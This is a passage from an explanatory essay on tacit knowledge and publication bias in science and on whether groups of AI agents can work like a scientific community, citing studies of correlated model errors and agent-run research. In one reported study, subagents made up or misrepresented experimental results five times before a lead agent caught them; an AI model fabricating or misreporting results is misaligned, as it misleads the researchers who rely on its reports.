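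Sometimes the instructions were stricter than necessary. One laboratory gave others the equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A British group found such electrodes impossible to make. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both versions worked. Collins thinks cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

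The inventors could not have written complete instructions, because they did not fully understand the laser. One builder had four conflicting theories of how it worked. Some scientists also withheld information by answering visitors' questions but volunteering nothing, and visitors often didn't know what to ask. A member of the Canadian laboratory said an article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

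Collins's study was small and covered only one device, a laser, and he accepted that somebody might build it from published sources or reinvent it. A later article gave scale drawings and even part numbers. An American laboratory decided to follow it but first telephoned its authors to check the measurements.

### Unwritten, bodily and shared

Collins later decided that he had been treating several kinds of tacit knowledge as one. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he uses "relational" for knowledge that could be written down but hasn't been, perhaps because its holder is keeping it secret or doesn't realise that others need to be told. The length of the laser's wire is an example.

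Somatic tacit knowledge, such as a cyclist's balance, is in the body. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people learn it by taking part. A cyclist in traffic needs it to judge whether a driver will give way, which depends on local habits. Collins's example is a master baker. Machines can do much of the baker's work, but somebody still has to judge how much a loaf can vary and still be acceptable.

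Collins thinks people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit. The bicycle formula shows how this might work, since a computer with sensors can apply it many times a second. He thinks collective knowledge is the only kind that we can't make explicit by any method we can now foresee.

Collins also writes that much of what the laser builders knew was relational. A longer article with photographs could have conveyed a good deal of it if the builders had known which details mattered. The laser case, his most famous, therefore shows that papers are incomplete, but it is weak evidence that machines can never learn some parts of science. Pinch (2013) also questions some of Collins's examples and the conclusions he draws from them.

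### Grease and patience

A later case involved skill as well as missing facts. Physicists who build gravitational-wave detectors want mirrors made of a material that vibrates for a long time when struck. They measure this with the quality factor, Q. The vibration falls to half its size in a time of

t = 0.22 × Q / f

where f is the number of vibrations per second. A group at Moscow State University reported values of Q up to 400 million for sapphire. For a crystal that vibrates 40,000 times a second, this means that the vibration takes about 37 minutes to halve. For around 20 years, nobody outside Moscow measured more than about 50 million, or less than five minutes.

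In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) describes how a group at Glasgow University finally measured a high quality factor (Q) in sapphire. Its members visited Moscow for a week in 1998, and a Russian physicist then worked in Glasgow for a week, but neither visit produced a high value. He returned in the summer of 1999, and after another week they measured a Q of more than 100 million.

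The crystal hangs in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, and friction against the thread drains its energy. The Moscow group had mentioned in a book that a film of fat, such as pork fat, was important where the two touched, but did not explain how much to use or how to apply it. In Glasgow the Russian physicist greased fine silk thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. This worked only for people with the right kind of skin, so the Glasgow notebooks recorded whose grease was on the thread.

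He also used a shorter thread and spent half as long pumping out the air, which left time for more attempts. Above all, he was patient. When several runs gave the same low value, he kept making tiny changes for days, where the Glasgow group would once have accepted the result after a morning.

Collins has since put most of this into words, which suggests that much of it had gone unwritten only because nobody had noticed it. The right amount of care is harder to describe. He proposes that authors report how difficult an experiment was, for example that the first success took 17 months and 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes about seven runs. A person or a language model reading that would know how long to keep trying.

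### What experts ignore

Scientists also use unwritten knowledge to decide what to read. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes a survey in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. Its author was a physics professor, and one respondent called it professionally done. But the physicists recognised it as fringe science and chose not to pursue it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the journal's authors mostly cited one another, and the argument resembled familiar attacks on relativity.

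Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn this kind of judgement mainly by talking within small groups of experts, and that language models have no access to those conversations. If so, models would be least reliable about the newest science, before a consensus has been published.

Some of the physicists' reasons leave public traces. A program could count an author's earlier papers or measure how often a journal's authors cite one another. Collins and Thorne object that it is hard to know where to set the cutoff. A program could learn a cutoff from papers that experts have ignored, but it would also learn the experts' mistakes, like that of Semmelweis's colleagues, who wrongly dismissed him.

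Collins and Thorne support their case with a simple variation on the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about choosing between doors. ChatGPT failed it in 2023, and about a year later models succeeded. Collins and Thorne think the models improved because people had written about the variation or developers had added a correction by hand, not because the models reasoned better. When they invented another variation, models and people responded very differently.

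Their explanation may be right for that puzzle, but it is less convincing for the open Erdős problems that AI systems have solved. If nobody had published a solution, a model could not have learned one from people's writing.

### The written tip of science

Georgescu and Narayanamurti compare scientific knowledge to an iceberg in *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?* The tip is the published record, and one database of it holds about 170 million publications. About 35% of these are free to read, and publishers' deals with AI companies raise the share available for AI training to just under half. Below the surface are laboratory notebooks, manuals and technical reports, many of which are hard to find. Further down is knowledge that exists only in people's memories.

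Much of what scientists leave out of their papers is what did not work. They share this knowledge in conversation, over lunch with a technician or at a conference, and some of it is lost when someone leaves. Georgescu and Narayanamurti conclude that a model trained on papers gets information about what worked but little about how or why, and that AI will therefore struggle to make truly novel discoveries in many fields.

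The conclusion is too broad if it includes hypotheses, since Swanson proposed fish oil for Raynaud's disease from reading alone. Experience seems to matter more for testing a proposal than for making one. For instance, scientists overrode several of Robin's suggestions for how to run its experiments on eye disease.

Georgescu and Narayanamurti treat mathematics as an apparent exception, partly because mathematicians write down more of what they know. A reader who replied to their essay on the Cosmos Institute site offers another explanation. In mathematics and programming, a machine can try something, see it fail and try again, so it can learn some of the skill that papers leave out through practice. This is much harder in biology, where each attempt needs cells, equipment and time.

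Georgescu and Narayanamurti also suggest a direct test in which developers would train one model only on what worked in a field and another on the failures as well, then compare the two on the same tasks. Unlike anecdotes about great scientists' mistakes, this would show how much the missing failures matter.

They accept that people could record much more than they do. AI tools could collect records of failures from many electronic notebooks and turn them into guides. Researchers can film their procedures, although watching a film doesn't give the viewer the skill. Robots could learn by practising in the laboratory. But unwritten knowledge gives a laboratory or company an advantage over its competitors, so many have little reason to share it.

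Robots could help with details that nobody thinks to mention, because they can log every setting. A log of the laser experiments might have shown that the wire's length mattered. But it would contain only what somebody had chosen to measure, and few people would think to record details such as whose ear a thread had touched.

### Can a trained model form a hunch?

In *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee raises a different objection, which would apply even if scientists wrote everything down. He begins with something models do well. He gave ChatGPT nine paragraphs of an unpublished essay he wrote in 2012 about a maple syrup theft. It named him as the author but could not give a specific reason.

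ChatGPT had apparently learned his style in training without anyone describing it. This also weakens an argument Collins made in 1974. He argued that people who do algebra know when two x's mean the same thing, and that no list of rules could cover every case. Language models have learned to use x correctly from examples, without such a list.

Lee worries about what happens after training, when the model's internal numbers stop changing. A scientist's brain keeps picking up patterns during an experiment, often as hunches that the scientist can't yet explain. A trained model can do this only to a very limited extent. An agent can keep only so much text in view, so on a long project it has to write notes, clear its working text and start again from the notes. Lee compares this to an office that hires a different temporary worker every week. Each new worker can read the previous one's notes,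 but the notes leave out any hunches that the previous worker couldn't put into words. Branwen made a similar comparison with amnesia.

Readers of Understanding AI, which published Lee's article, suggested that developers could train the next version of a model on what an agent has seen and done. Training only on the agent's notes would still leave out the hunches, but with the raw measurements and images, the new model might learn patterns nobody had described, as ChatGPT learned Lee's style. Another reader doubted that this would help much, because models learn slowly from new data. Lee had published articles for years before ChatGPT recognised him, whereas a new experiment may produce only a few results.

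Notes are enough for some discoveries. In Anthropic's search for enzymes, the agents found the repeated DNA in jumbo phages even though the work was split across 949 separate sessions. But an agent could describe that pattern in a sentence and pass it on. Lee's argument is strongest for ideas that take weeks to become clear enough to write down.

### A trial with 153 novices

If written sources leave out much of what laboratory work requires, a model trained on them may not help a beginner much. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with a randomised trial of 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The participants worked on a set of biology tasks without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Seventy-six could use the internet but not language models, and 77 could use both.

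Four people in the group with language models completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the other group (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), a difference that chance could easily explain. A later analysis that combined evidence from all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but that estimate was also uncertain, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

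The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. But it was too small to rule out a useful improvement, and would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate from 6% to 12%. It also does not show that tacit knowledge was the obstacle, since some participants may have asked the wrong questions or misapplied good answers. Experienced researchers, who already have the practical skills, might benefit more, and so might people using newer models.

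### Failures that nobody publishes

Even the published results are skewed toward positive findings, because researchers and journals prefer them to negative ones. This publication bias affects both people and AI systems that learn from papers.

Suppose several laboratories test the same drug, one after another. The first to get a positive result publishes it, the others move on, and nobody publishes a failure. If the drug works, each test has an 80% chance of a positive result. If it does not, each has a 5% chance. A reader who thinks at first that the drug is as likely to work as not then sees one positive paper. How far the paper should change the reader's mind depends on how many laboratories were prepared to try:

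| Laboratories prepared to try | Chance of a positive paper if the drug does not work | Chance that the drug works, given the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 94% |
| 5 | 23% | 82% |
| 20 | 64% | 61% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

The paper could be identical in every row, so even a more capable model could not tell from the text how many failures went unpublished. It might guess from how popular the subject was.

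Publication bias also makes real effects look larger. Suppose a treatment improves an outcome by 0.2 standard deviations, and each study compares two groups of 25 people. By the usual test, a study this small counts as positive only if the measured effect is at least 0.55. Only about one study in ten would meet that threshold, and the average effect in those studies would be about 0.69, more than three times the true one. If journals published only these, reading more of them would make a person or a program more confident in the wrong number. Davies's idea of combining many weak tests therefore works only if the negative results are available too.

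When researchers repeated published studies in large projects in psychology and cancer biology, many of the original effects did not reappear, and others were much smaller than reported. A program that treats every published finding as a fact will therefore build on many that are wrong or exaggerated.

However, a result can be right even when others fail to repeat it. For years, Western laboratories could not reproduce the Moscow group's values for sapphire because they lacked the skill, though the values were correct. Scientists could tell whether a TEA laser worked, because a working one was powerful enough to make the laboratory wall smoke. But when Joseph Weber claimed in the 1960s to have detected gravitational waves, scientists disagreed about whether a good detector should find any and about which repetitions had been done properly, so repeating the experiment could not settle the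 dispute alone.

Reasoning can sometimes help interpret a failed replication. In the sapphire experiment, many mistakes could drain energy from the crystal, but few could add it. A low measurement was therefore weak evidence against a high one, and a careful reader could have worked this out without visiting Moscow. In many other experiments, mistakes can either raise or lower the result, so someone has to find out what the two laboratories did differently.

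### Three links in a chain

Errors in the record do more damage when a conclusion depends on several findings at once, as it does in the ABC method. Suppose a chain has three links, each with a 50% chance of being true, and the links are independent. The chance that all three hold is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

or 12.5%. Even if each link were 90% likely to be true, all three would hold only about 73% of the time, and a chain of seven such links would be more likely to contain a false one than not.

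The links may not be independent. If all three come from the same laboratory and depend on the same faulty instrument, they will tend to be right or wrong together. The chance that all three hold could then be as high as 50%, although the three papers would provide little more evidence than one.

Weak links matter less when several separate chains lead to the same conclusion, as with Swanson's eleven connections between magnesium and migraine. If six independent chains each have a 12.5% chance of holding throughout, like the one above, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.875⁶, or about 55%. But a chain can lead to a false conclusion even when every link is true, as the arginine chain might.

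Repeating the experiments behind a chain can also help. If researchers confirm one of the three links and raise its probability from 50% to 95%, the chance that the whole chain holds rises from 12.5% to about 24%. Doing the same for all three raises it to about 86%, but testing the conclusion directly might have cost less.

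## Can many AI agents do the work of a scientific community?

Most readers would not check every link in a chain of findings, but a scientific community can share the work. One laboratory repeats the first experiment, another doubts the second, and a third remembers a measurement that rules out the conclusion. Some members pursue approaches that others think hopeless, and the community teaches newcomers the methods that work. A single reader, human or machine, can divide a job into steps but has no colleague to disagree with. Developers now run AI agents in groups, sometimes thousands at a time, and some researchers expect these groups to work as communities do.

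### The case for a society of agents

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in *Science*, that intelligence has always grown socially. They say each earlier leap came from a new way for individuals to combine, not from better individual brains. Language let people build on what earlier generations knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions coordinate people for longer than a lifetime. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding the economy that the accounts helped to run.

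Evans and colleagues extend the idea of the collective brain to machines. An agent can copy itself, give the copies different parts of a problem and combine their results. They expect the next leap to look more like the growth of a city, with people and agents working together, than the rise of a single giant mind. They also want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. A court, for example, works because everyone knows what a judge, an attorney and a jury do, whoever fills the roles.

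Evans and colleagues draw their main evidence about machines from single models. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B reason step by step before answering, and their reasoning often reads like a discussion in which one voice proposes an answer and another questions it. The researchers deliberately strengthened this pattern and report that it contributes to the models' accuracy on hard problems. This suggests that disagreement helps reasoning, but it also weakens the case for large groups, since one model can apparently produce such a discussion by itself.

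The network scientist Petter Holme, who admires Evans's work, objected in a blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, that groups can also make people stupider. He sees the diminishing returns from academic research as a sign that collective intelligence does not keep growing with group size. If the benefits and harms of working in groups now balance, neither people nor agents trained on their work may get much further. Holme accepts that nobody knows whether they do. He also distrusts promises of breakthroughs from people with an interest in them, and three members of a research team at Google wrote the essay.

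Diminishing returns in science are weak evidence of collective stupidity, because the burden of knowledge, the growing amount researchers must learn before they can contribute, would also slow science down. Machines lighten that burden. Holme's doubts about reasoning from human society to AI are harder to answer, because people in a community differ in upbringing, training and surroundings, while a thousand agents may all be copies of one program.

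### Why a thousand copies can count as ten

Suppose N agents answer the same question and each has a probability p of being right. Their errors have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if one agent's mistake makes another's no more likely and 1 if they are always wrong together. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of agents that are right as

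p(1 − p)/N × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

For a group of independent agents, the last factor is 1, and the variance is simply p(1 − p) divided by the number of agents. The effective number of agents is therefore the size of the independent group that would have the same variance:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The statistician Leslie Kish applied the same correction to surveys, where ten people from one street tell a pollster less than ten people from all over the country. With 1,000 agents and ρ = 0.1, the formula gives 1,000/100.9, or about 10. Adding more agents can never take the effective number above 1/ρ:

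| Number of agents | Effective number, ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| Upper limit | 100 | 10 | 2 |

Correlation between agents can make a majority vote much less accurate. If each agent is right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 independent agents will be right about 98% of the time. At ρ = 0.1, the same 101 agents count as about nine independent ones, and a majority of nine is right only about 73% of the time. The comparison is approximate, because two groups with the same variance can still differ in how often the majority is right.

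The formula applies when agents pool their answers to one question. Its limit doesn't apply to agents that divide up a job, like those that searched Anthropic's genetic data, because each one reads something different. Pooling also matters less when a proof checker can pick out one correct answer from thousands of wrong ones, as with the agents that worked on Navier–Stokes.

Extra attempts can still be useless if the agents share the same weaknesses. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of solving a problem, a thousand attempts will almost certainly include a success. But a model could also average a 1% success rate by always solving one problem in a hundred and never solving the rest, and then a thousand copies would do no better than one.

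### How alike are the models?

Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Some of the agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer can fool people too.

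These similarities also make models less reliable at checking each other's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their answers correct when they made the same mistakes it did.

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 between the errors of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama, which come from three different developers. At the average correlation of about 0.6, the three models are equivalent to roughly 1.4 independent ones.

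A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but if each question had four options, at least one of 15 blind guessers would be right about as often, so that figure would not show that the models collectively knew almost everything. Varied answers are useful only to someone who can tell which one is correct.

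Discussion can make agents more alike. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, gave exam questions and maths problems to groups of up to 30 agents, mostly copies of small models. After the agents had read one another's answers and revised their own, 30 copies of one model produced only as much variety as one or two independent agents. On the maths problems, 30 agents that rechecked only their own answers produced as much variety as about six independent agents. Debate was no more accurate than having agents recheck their own answers. Mixing three families of models raised the limit on variety among debating agents on the maths problems from the equivalent of about 1.8 independent agents to 2.9.

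These figures include agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones, so a low number on an exam is not always a bad sign. It is more worrying on an open problem, where a community benefits from trying many approaches.

The evidence on open-ended tasks is less settled. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked each of 15 models for 50 metaphors about time. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river. But the answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and changing the prompt produced more variety. Nobody had collected answers from people for comparison, and people may compare time to a river just as often.

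### Two unpublished research questions

Research is a harder test than exam questions because nobody can look up the answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike its training data. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

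A separate agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 led each project. It had six days, $3,000 for running the model and a separate budget for experiments, and it could hand work to subagents, including one that acted as a referee. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments. They did all the engineering themselves, except for one software bug that the researchers fixed. The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

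Both agents began with ideas much like the authors' early ones but abandoned them after small tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With about 110 hours left, it began a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

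The AI referee never accepted a draft in 15 rounds of revision, and it pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Human authors can also refuse to start again, but in a scientific community their rivals are free to try a different approach.

The AI referee saw only bad papers, so we can't tell whether it would have rejected good ones too. Human refereeing is also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results suggested that a second round of reviewing would reject about half of the accepted papers.

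The study covered only two questions, too few to show how often agents fail at research. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own methods, which they had spent months developing. Some of the study's leaders also disclose that they were already sceptical of claims that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But a friendlier reviewer would also have noticed several of the faults. For example, the agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and both papers exceeded the page limit. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

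### Groups compared with single agents

Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the data-detection project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a mode that coordinates several agents. It found a better dataset than the first agent, but it made most of the same mistakes and used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days. Because the model and software also changed, the run does not show what the extra agents contributed.

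Other comparisons have found small benefits or none. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes VirSci, in which agents discuss research ideas as a virtual scientific community. VirSci's ideas scored 5.24 for novelty, compared with 4.94 for those of AI Scientist, a single-agent system. VirSci did best with eight members and five rounds of discussion, so a larger group was not always better. Even this small advantage may not mean better research, since the AI ideas that Si and colleagues tested lost their lead in novelty once people carried them out.

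A group can also look better because it uses more computing. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared a team with a single agent on household chores in a text-based simulation. With equal numbers of calls to the model, they did about equally well. When the team received two to three times as much computing, the team and the single agent still each succeeded on 73.9% of tasks. Chores are a poor substitute for research, but the comparison shows why the computing budget matters. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that a fair test in science would also have to match the models, the time allowed, the human help and the rules for stopping.

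Groups of agents are more promising when their members can check one another's reasoning. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that an agent with a correct step can present an argument that the others can verify. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiments, subagents made up or misrepresented results five times, and the lead agent caught all five because it was instructed to double-check their work. Such checking cannot replace a laboratory test where one is needed.

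### What happens when scientists use AI

Most scientists who use AI still work with other people, and there is far more evidence about them than about communities of agents. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu, Evans and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. They used a language model to identify papers whose research had used AI, and found about 311,000. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

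The AI papers covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They took samples of AI papers and other papers, and measured the distance from each sample's centre to its most distant paper. This distance was typically 4.63% smaller for the AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited each other 22% less often. Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards subjects that already have plenty of data, where they tend to duplicate one another's work.

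Hao and colleagues describe this as a contraction of science, which their comparison does not establish. As a group, AI papers can cover less ground than other papers without narrowing science as a whole, particularly if scientists would not have written the AI papers otherwise. The benefits to individuals may also partly reflect who chooses to use AI. These benefits remained when the team compared scientists with similar early careers, but they accept that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Most of the papers also used older kinds of machine learning, though early data on language models look similar.

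Teams that used AI had 1.33 fewer people on average than teams that did not. Most of the difference was in the number of junior scientists, which averaged about 2.0 on AI teams and 2.9 on other teams. If programs take over the work that beginners used to do, fewer people may learn the unwritten skills that laboratories pass on in person. However, junior scientists who used AI were more likely than others to later lead projects.

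Hao and colleagues recommend building AI systems that help scientists collect new kinds of data, especially on subjects with little data. Otherwise, a larger group of agents analysing existing data could crowd into the same well-studied areas.
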